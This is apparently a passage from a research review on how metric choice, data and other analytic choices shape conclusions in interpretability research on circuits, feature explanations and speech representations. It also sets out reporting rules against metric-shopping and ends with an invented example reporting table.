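The explanations of ordinary texts stayed the same, and so did the model's performance on both datasets. On two other datasets, performance fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified ordinary texts as edited. After the change, random words scored higher than any real method had before. The change also reversed the ranking of the three real methods on film reviews.

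Sufficiency rose less, by an average of 0.05 on film reviews and 0.20 on questions. On film reviews, the model was already 86% confident when given only the selected words, which left little room for improvement.

A test can still be gamed even when its model has been trained on edited text. Hsia and colleagues also examined a test in which a separate evaluator, trained on randomly masked text, predicts the label from the explanation. As the explanation for each review, they chose the ten words most typical of the label the original model had predicted, without checking which words that model had used. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the original model's 92.5% on full reviews to pass the test.

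These results matter for methods that developers tune to a test. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce attributions with the best possible deletion and insertion scores. They don't change the classifier, so they can't use Hsia and colleagues' detector trick. But their network could still learn which pixels disrupt the classifier's predictions when replaced, instead of which pixels the classifier normally relies on. They try to reduce such shortcuts, for example by training on regions of varying size instead of single pixels.

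Hsia and colleagues don't object to optimising a score, since a good benchmark should reward efforts to do well on it. But a high deletion score for a method trained on deletion mainly shows that the training worked. Better evidence would come from testing the method with a replacement not used in its training, and from testing a different claim, such as whether its credits predict the effect of changing one region at a time.

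## How much does the measure matter compared with other choices?

Besides the measure, researchers choose the inputs, the search method, the replacement signals and the layers they report. Any of these could explain why two papers disagree. Two studies from 2026 each varied several choices within a single experiment. In one, fixing the measure made conclusions more consistent than fixing any other single choice. In the other, the researchers concluded that the data matter more than the measure.

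### Seven choices in a search for circuits

Mahale varied seven choices in combination when searching for circuits in GPT-2 small. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about where in the network it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed). A company might file this kind of claim under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions.

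No circuit passed the threshold in 8,279 of the 15,840 specifications, which left 7,561 claims. Mahale's main statistic is the flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different claims:

1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)),

where *N* is the number of specifications that produced a claim and *n* is the number that produced a particular one. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim was "early layers, distributed", with 41.1% of specifications, and the next was "late layers, sparse", with 28.5%. These two claims contradict each other about where the same model does the same task.

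Mahale then recomputed the flip rate using only pairs of specifications that had one choice in common.

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure | 59.4% |
| How signals outside the circuit are replaced | 70.1% |
| What the search optimises | 70.2% |
| Pass threshold | 70.7% |
| Which corrupted prompts supply the replacements | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
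| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The measure made the largest difference to whether pairs agreed, although most still disagreed after Mahale held it constant. It explained only 0.7% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the interaction between the two choices about replacement signals explained 78.8%. An interaction means that the effect of one choice depends on the other.

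### How both results can be true

Each search in this design produces circuits of several sizes, and the measure only determines afterwards which size, if any, passes. Changing the measure can therefore change the claims by selecting a different size or by rejecting every size. Rejecting every size can affect the flip rate without changing the size of any circuit.

Suppose one replacement signal always leads to large circuits and another always leads to small ones, whichever measure the researcher uses. Suppose also that 100 large and 10 small circuits pass under measure 1, while 10 large and 100 small ones pass under measure 2. The measure explains none of the variance in size once the replacement signal is known. But two circuits picked at random from all those that passed differ in size 50% of the time, compared with 17% for two that passed under the same measure. Something similar could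 have happened in Mahale's study, because some measures rejected far more specifications than others.

The table also understates the importance of replacement signals, because they involve two choices, the method and the prompts, and the table fixes only one choice at a time. Suppose replacement method 1 gives large circuits with prompts A and small ones with prompts B, while method 2 does the reverse. Fixing either the method or the prompts still leaves an even mix of large and small circuits, and only fixing both removes the variation. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. Since the replacement signals largely determined the size, fixing both choices about them might have lowered the flip rate more than fixing the measure did.

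The variance shares come from a statistical model fitted to the results. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), a paper on ranking analytic choices by importance, warns that such a model can give inaccurate importance scores if it misses part of the pattern in the results. The flip rates avoid this problem because they come directly from the claims, but they depend heavily on which specifications remained.

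### How solid is the flip rate?

Almost every specification that used comprehensiveness survived, so the measure accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%. The imbalance is larger among pairs that share a measure, about 77% of which use comprehensiveness, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the group's size. The 59.4% flip rate therefore mostly reflects comprehensiveness, and a field that standardised on KL could get a very different figure.

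Mahale also designed the rules that turn circuits into claims, and different rules would give different flip rates. Changing the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed kept the rate between 70% and 77%. Dropping size from the claim lowered it to 57.3%, and a simpler claim with only two possible versions flipped in 39.5% of pairs. Even the lowest of these rates leaves far less agreement than Mahale thinks an auditor should require, but the finding that 73% of pairs disagree applies to this set of claims, not to circuits in general.

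Differences in circuit size also distort the comparison with random circuits. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 67.7%, so the real circuits seemed less consistent than random ones. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and always leads to the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, real circuits had a lower flip rate than random ones (27.5% versus 42.3%).

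A defender of circuit research could reply that different circuits may do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a task where models copy a token from earlier in the text. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but the connections shared across most token-frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

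Mahale's circuits don't seem to be interchangeable in this way. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected for two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies. The difference may arise because Makou and colleagues varied only token frequency, while Mahale also varied the search and the replacement signals.

All of Mahale's results come from one small model and one task. A repeat on Pythia-160M was planned but had not been run by August 2026.

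### Which vowels, and how many?

Khaous and Wisniewski studied speech because researchers can know how vowels should be arranged without using a model. Software can measure the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract from a recording, and these place each vowel on a two-dimensional map. A speech model's representation scores well if vowels far apart on the map are also far apart in the model's activations.

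They scored 27 representations in 15 languages. Sixteen were trained models or simple acoustic features, and the other 11 were controls (nine untrained networks and an image model at two settings). Under RSA, the median score was 0.900 for pre-trained speech and audio models, 0.854 for acoustic features based on the sound spectrum, and 0.502 for untrained networks.

Because the measures have different scales, the researchers expressed the pre-trained models' lead over the spectral features as a share of the gap between an untrained network's score and a perfect score. The lead was 9.4% under RSA, 8.7% under CKA and 6.7% under Procrustes. The three measures also ranked the 27 representations almost identically, though the rankings agreed less without the controls.

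The choice of vowels had a larger effect on the scores. Khaous and Wisniewski drew random sets from the dataset's 28 English vowel categories, 500 at each of several sizes. They then measured how much better HuBERT-large, a pre-trained speech model, scored than a standard set of spectral features.

| Vowels in the set | Average lead | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
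| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |

The number of vowels hardly changed the average lead. But two researchers who each picked five vowels at random would get leads that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the average lead of 0.0545. If the leads were normally distributed, the spectral features would be ahead in about 35% of five-vowel sets, compared with under 1% of twenty-vowel sets.

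Random sets can be unrealistic, for example if all five vowels sound alike. Keeping only sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages lowered the standard deviation for five vowels by about a fifth, to 0.113, which is still twice the average lead.

### Scores moved more than rankings

The paper's results only partly support its subtitle, *What You Compare Beats How You Compare It*. For English, the table shows how well two rankings of the representations agree when the researcher changes either the vowels or the measure.

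| Change | All 27 representations | Without the 11 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Another set of 20 vowels | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Another set of 14 vowels | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Procrustes instead of RSA | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Another set of 5 vowels | 0.54 | 0.31 |

With 14 or more vowels, changing the measure disturbed the ranking more than changing the vowels did. The reverse was true only with five vowels. Khaous and Wisniewski note this and point out that some languages have vowel inventories of about that size, including Spanish with five and Mandarin with seven. An earlier result by Brown and colleagues, cited in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), fits the pattern for larger vowel sets, since using only part of a dataset changed the similarity values but not the ranking of models.

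Large sets are stable partly because they overlap by chance. Two random sets of 20 vowels out of 28 share about 14 on average, while two random sets of five from the same 28 share about one. Researchers who chose 20 vowels from a much larger pool would probably disagree more.

Khaous and Wisniewski also measured the effects of the other choices on the scale that runs from an untrained network to a perfect score. Switching from a set of 14 vowels at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the lead by 10.7% of the scale, slightly more than the lead itself. Discarding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds changed it by 8.6%, merging the 28 English vowels into 12 by 8.3%, and changing the type of distance in RSA by 7.2%.

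They conclude that only the choice of vowels clearly stands out. That conclusion is too strong, because the uncertainty ranges for the other three choices all extend above 10.7%. Those ranges are wider partly because the range for the choice of vowels reflects repeated draws within English, while those for the duration rule and the type of distance reflect differences between 15 languages. The type of distance is arguably part of the measure, so the 7.2% is evidence against the idea that the measure hardly matters.

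The choice of layer can also create part of a model's lead. HuBERT-large has 25 layers to choose from, while the spectral features have one. Reporting the best layer of each therefore favours HuBERT-large, and Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this accounts for 46% of the typical reported margin.

### Other studies of unstable circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits change with the data and the search method. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when they redrew prompts at random from the same dataset, with repeats allowed, 0.79 when they generated new datasets, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

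The paraphrasing average leaves out one of the three tasks. For the five model-task combinations that all three tests cover, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Oddly, redrawing the same prompts caused more change than writing new ones. On the indirect-object task, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the first test but only 15% in the second, so the tests may have differed in more than the sampling.

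Changing the search settings could alter a circuit almost completely while barely affecting how often it disagreed with the model. Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings on the greater-than task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Six gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19–20% of prompts, but the overlap with the most typical circuit was as low as 0.09. These circuits had only 10 to 28 connections, so changing a few could lower the overlap a lot.

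They also report that KL and the rate of disagreement were highly correlated in all their experiments, which suggests that switching between these two measures would have mattered less than switching search methods. Even so, on the greater-than task, the circuit with the lowest disagreement (19%) had a slightly higher KL than the five circuits at 20%.

The 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small varied with the settings used, but they all drew on a small share of the model's connections. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

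Paraphrasing can have a much larger effect than the 0.80 suggests. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each prompt in a task where GPT-2 small must match verbs to singular or plural subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. The model also affects which wording changes matter. According to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), GPT-2 small's circuits for the indirect-object task depend strongly on the order of the two names, while Pythia's depend more on the surface wording.

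Wu, Tonin and Cevher also traced one apparent effect of the data to the measure. Miller and colleagues had found that a circuit's score can vary enormously between prompts. On one prompt, the error rose from 0.27 with 31 connections to about 80 with a larger circuit. The score is an error divided by the full model's response to the change of input, which is close to zero on some prompts. Without that division, the errors tended to be smaller on those prompts. A researcher who saw only the divided scores could wrongly blame the prompts or the circuit for the large errors.

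### What decides which choice dominates?

A choice's share of the variance depends on how different its options are. If two choices contribute equally and independently, each accounts for 50% of the variance. Tripling the spread of one choice's effects raises its share to 90% and lowers the other's to 10%, even though the other choice's effects are unchanged.

This explains much of the contrast between the two main studies. Khaous and Wisniewski used hundreds of sets of vowels but compared only three measures, all of which ignore rotation and uniform rescaling. Mahale compared measures that test different claims, such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but used only two prompt wordings and five random samples of similar prompts. If a study crossed Mahale's measures with the two groups of templates that Wu, Tonin and Cevher found, the data might well account for a much larger share of the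 variation in results.

The measure also mattered more in Mahale's study than in the vowel study because it determined which circuits counted as results, while every representation in the vowel study received a score under every measure. The measure can matter much less when researchers only rank circuits they have already found. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, for example, the replacement signal affected the rate of misranked circuits in ordinary models far more than the measure did.

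Similarity measures sometimes agree less well than they did on vowels. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared trained networks with recordings from primate brains. The measures disagreed about which networks were closer to the recordings, and even about whether a network was closer than a simple baseline.

When researchers break down the variance in a score, a choice they never varied gets no share of it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the instructions used in training explained far more of the variance in the deception probes' AUROC than the layer (2.7%), the training dataset (2.5%) or the choice of tokens (0.6%). The analysis scored probes only by AUROC, so we can't tell from these percentages whether different instructions would have scored best on recall at a low false positive rate.

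## Which reporting rules would guard against metric-shopping?

Reporting rules can limit metric-shopping, but some of them prevent much less than they seem to.

### How much selection can achieve

If a researcher compares their own method with an equally good one on five independent measures, there is a 97% chance that at least one measure will favour their own. If the measures' errors are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the probability that all five favour the other method is 1/6, so the chance falls to 83%.

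Requiring a statistically significant difference makes metric-shopping harder but doesn't prevent it. If there is no real difference, ten independent tests at the 5% level still have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one significant result. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) found about the same rate in simulations, and larger samples didn't lower it.

| Correlation between measures | Five measures: at least one favours the researcher's method | Ten measures: at least one false positive |
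|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 17% |

Half of all false positives favour the researcher's own method, so each measure has a 2.5% chance of giving that method a false win at the 5% significance level. With ten independent measures, the chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Requiring the same measure to give a significant win on a second, independent dataset lowers the chance to 0.6%. *Accumulating evidence across studies* likewise reports that keeping methods consistent protects against false findings.

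Repeating the experiment on new datasets guards against metric-shopping only if the measures disagree because of noise. If logit difference favours a method because it doesn't detect the method's main fault, it will favour that method on every dataset.

### Do researchers select their results?

Nearby fields show evidence of selective reporting. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, extracted 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of medical papers. Researchers often consider a model acceptable at 0.7, good at 0.8 and excellent at 0.9. More values fell just above these thresholds, and fewer just below, than would be expected from a smooth distribution. Journals' preference for impressive results could explain some of this, but the pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for impact.

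*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), a review of machine learning for fluid-related equations, describes something closer to metric-shopping. It cites nine papers that reported performance in non-standard ways, either to seem more successful or to conceal a negative result.

Researchers can also choose which models or datasets to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish the score of only one. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) made a worthless method look better than a standard one by reporting results on only 20 chosen datasets.

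Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of research on model internals, so we don't know how common metric-shopping is there. It is easy to do, since computing another measure on saved outputs takes almost no extra work. Honest researchers can do it too. In a survey that Stefan and Schönbrodt cite, more than 60% of respondents admitted to reporting outcome measures selectively, and they rated this the most defensible of the questionable practices listed.

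### Stating the claim before choosing the measure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that, before researchers look for an explanation, they specify which questions about the model it should answer, what forms it may take, and how to score its answers. For a circuit, the question could be what the model outputs when the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit. The permitted explanations would be subsets of the model's connections, and the score could be KL divergence.

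This takes a paragraph and some thought. It guards against claiming something the metric doesn't measure, such as treating a probe's success at reading a concept from activations as evidence that the model computes that concept.

This rule protects only weakly against metric-shopping. *Dead Salmons* concedes that a researcher can still choose a task on which a favoured explanation ranks first, and asks only that the researcher disclose the choice. A claim also rarely determines which measure to use. For example, KL divergence, total variation and the share of matching answers all fit the claim "This circuit reproduces the model's predictions", but they can rank circuits differently.

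### Naming the measure and threshold in advance

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for behavioural experiments on AI systems, and most of it would also suit research on internals. Researchers using the template name the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, and disclose any pilot tests.

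Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned earlier. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

A few researchers have already preregistered studies of model internals. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) examines holonomy, which is roughly how much activation space twists around a point. Richards predicted more of it in planes defined by two active autoencoder features than in planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. The preregistered plan fixed the measure, the smallest difference that would matter and the conditions for each verdict. Holonomy was about 25% lower in the active planes. Without the plan, Richards could have searched for a measure that supported the prediction without readers knowing.

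Fixed thresholds can also make failures more informative. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical thresholds for its claims about small transformers and says some of its most useful results came from missing them. One was that, near the end of training, attribution patching scores ran opposite to the measured effects of patching.

A plan helps only if researchers follow it or disclose their changes. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite an analysis in which 46.8% of Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical evidence, had made a major change to the outcomes in their protocols. Software can make it harder to change a plan unnoticed. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the program would not start an experiment unless the protocol file exactly matched the committed version.

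A preregistered test may still be unable to detect the harm it is meant to find. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested whether flaws in a set of examples distorted the ranking of autoencoder features. The preregistered rule returned "ranking harm not shown". Chen then planted a similar flaw in real data, and the rule detected no harm in any of 200 trials in which half the features had the flaw. The planted flaw had hardly changed the ranking, so there may have been no harm to detect. It is still unknown whether the test could detect real harm.

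The strongest objection is that much research on internals is exploratory, and a researcher who doesn't yet know what a component does can't say in advance how to score it. Vaccaro's answer is to label exploratory work clearly instead of forbidding it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) does this with a table that gives the status of each analysis, including whether the researchers wrote its decision rule before seeing the result.

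Chen shows how to test an exploratory finding. To score an explanation of a feature, researchers often give a language model the explanation and some short texts with marked tokens, then ask whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen noticed that texts on which the feature was inactive tended to have more marks. A rule that only counted marks had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative examples) of 0.905, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen found this rule after seeing the data, so it could have been a fluke. Chen then fixed the rule and preregistered a test on 500 new features, where the rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844.

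Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes undisclosed searching easy. But it also makes preregistration easy to fake, because anyone can run an experiment on a public model first and register the plan afterwards. Disclosing pilot tests helps only if researchers are honest. A preregistered result is therefore more convincing when it uses data that didn't exist at registration, such as activations from a model released later.

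### One standard measure, or all of them?

Requiring everyone in a field to use the same measure would prevent shopping between measures, but researchers would start optimising for the standard one. The pile-up of AUROC values just above round numbers shows that a shared measure can become a target. Hsia and colleagues greatly inflated comprehensiveness scores without improving the explanations. A standard measure would also leave researchers' other choices open. In Mahale's circuit study, most pairs of specifications that shared a measure still led to different claims.

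Reporting every measure computed is a better default, because it lets readers see a reversal that a single number would hide. Chen compared two models that read an explanation of a neuron and predict its activation on each token. Across 400 neurons, predictions from Jev, a commercial model, had an average correlation of 0.197 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Under rank correlation, GPT-4 was slightly ahead (0.083 to 0.074), although the difference was not quite significant. Chen had named the ordinary correlation as the primary measure in advance, so readers know the choice didn't depend on this result.

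Full reporting creates its own multiple-testing problem, because the more tests a paper includes, the more false positives it will contain. Chen applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests, to the 19 *p*-values in the main text. Three results that had looked significant no longer were, including one with a *p*-value of 0.0094.

Checklists could require researchers to report every metric they compute, but often don't. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items for feature attribution studies, including the reference input, the number of random samples and known failure modes. The ninth is to report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. A researcher could compute infidelity, comprehensiveness, insertion and deletion, report only the best result, and still comply. Requiring every computed faithfulness measure to be reported would close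 this gap. The checklist doesn't cover circuits or sparse autoencoders, so research on those would need its own version.

### Baselines, anchors and noise

*Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper gives an AI equivalent, in which a probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

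A null baseline reveals this kind of problem. Researchers can build one by randomising some or all of the weights, rotating the activations randomly, shuffling the labels or, when comparing networks, shuffling the pairing of inputs between them. Several of these take no more computation than running the model once. Twenty random draws are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible *p*-value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

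Chen proposes a similar standard for explanation scores. A score counts as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every simple rule that ignores the explanation, and stops beating them when the explanation is replaced with a shuffled one. Failing this standard doesn't show that a language model used such a rule. When Chen removed the clue in the number of marks, a Llama model's score changed by only 0.001. But the mark-counting baseline shows that a high score can't establish that the explanation is good, whether or not the model used the clue.

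An anchor is a case whose correct score researchers already know, such as the full model, whose KL divergence from itself is zero. Anchors can expose a bad measure. For example, one autoencoder test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 imperfect ones. Noise levels show which differences are too small to trust.

Reporting baselines, anchors and noise levels makes it harder to pass off an uninformative measure as impressive, but it doesn't stop a researcher from choosing between two measures that both pass these checks. Researchers also choose the baseline. Almost any method beats completely random weights, while a partly trained network is harder to beat.

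### Showing every defensible specification

In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, researchers list the reasonable options for each analytic choice and run every combination. For example, four measures, three replacement signals and two sets of prompts give 24 combinations. Simonsohn and colleagues (2020) added the specification curve, which plots the results in order of size and shows which choices produced each one.

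The reason for doing this is that results often change when independent analysts make these choices themselves. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* describes a project in which analysts reanalysed 100 published social science findings, each at least five times, using the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or the opposite effect.

A multiverse analysis makes it much harder to hide the choice of specification, but it can take a lot of computing power, and the researcher still decides what to include. Suppose ten sound specifications all favour method A. Adding 30 specifications that use measures irrelevant to the claim, and that favour A half the time by chance, lowers A's share from 100% to about 63%. A critic could use such additions to make a solid result look fragile, and a supporter of A could hide a result's fragility by keeping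 the set narrow.

Mahale avoided hand-picking by using only published options and registering them in advance, and wrote abstracts for both possible outcomes beforehand. But published options can still be bad. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, and Mahale excluded it and reported the failure. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* notes that a smaller set with a theoretical justification often gives clearer answers, and allows giving more weight to more plausible options.

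Results from different measures can't be averaged, so a researcher may have to report how often each method wins under each measure. A method's share of wins isn't the probability that it is better, because the specifications aren't a random sample.

### Checking the measure and the raw outputs

A researcher can justify a measure by testing it where the right answer is known, for example on small models built to contain particular circuits. Only this rule directly addresses whether a measure favours the better method. Such testing takes a lot of work, and a good result is only a first check because it may not carry over to ordinary models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that KL misranked discovered circuits more often in ordinary models than in purpose-built ones, whichever replacement signal the researchers used. The tasks and circuits also differed between the two kinds of model,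 so the cause is unclear.

Releasing raw outputs lets other researchers try measures that a paper left out. Chen could recompute scores for 1,001 stored tests of explanations because Neuronpedia, a public database of model features, had kept each judgement. Of the recomputed scores, 112 differed from the displayed ones. But the database hadn't stored which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code.

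For a comparison of output distributions, the most useful data to release are the logits for every prompt. With 10,000 token positions, a vocabulary of 150,000 and two bytes per number, the logits take up 3 gigabytes per method. Averages take almost no space, but readers can't calculate total variation from an average KL.

Vaccaro points out that releasing the final experiment doesn't reveal the versions a researcher tried and abandoned, and that reviewers rarely have time to test alternatives. Raw outputs are therefore best as a supplement to full reporting. For exploratory work, combining the two is probably the best option, because it takes little effort and doesn't require researchers to predict what they will find. For a paper that claims one method is better, researchers should also name the primary measure and threshold in advance.

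### A model reporting table

This table reports an invented comparison of two methods for finding circuits, A and B. The researchers ran each method five times.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 200 connections, A's circuits match the full model's predictions more closely than B's. |
| Primary measure and threshold, registered in advance | KL(full model‖circuit) on 500 new prompts. A wins if the whole 95% interval for its advantage is above 0.02. |
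| Primary result | A 0.14, B 0.19. Advantage 0.05 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.07), so A wins. |
| Every other measure computed | Total variation: A 0.17, B 0.20. Same top answer: A 91%, B 92%. Logit difference recovered: A 84%, B 97%. |
| Null baseline and anchors | KL is 2.90 for random circuits of the same size, 0.11 for the published circuit and 0 for the full model. |
| Noise | The standard deviation of KL between runs is 0.014 for each method. |
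| All 24 specifications | A wins 6 of 6 with KL, 6 of 6 with total variation, 4 of 6 with top answers and 1 of 6 with logit difference. |
| Test with known circuits | KL preferred the better circuit in 91% of pairs, and logit difference did so in 78%. |
| Changes to the plan | The researchers added logit difference after seeing the KL results, so that comparison is exploratory. |
| Raw outputs | Logits for every prompt and run, all circuits found, and the code. |
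| Conclusion | A's circuits are closer to the model's full output distribution. B's recover more of the preference for the right answer over the wrong one. |
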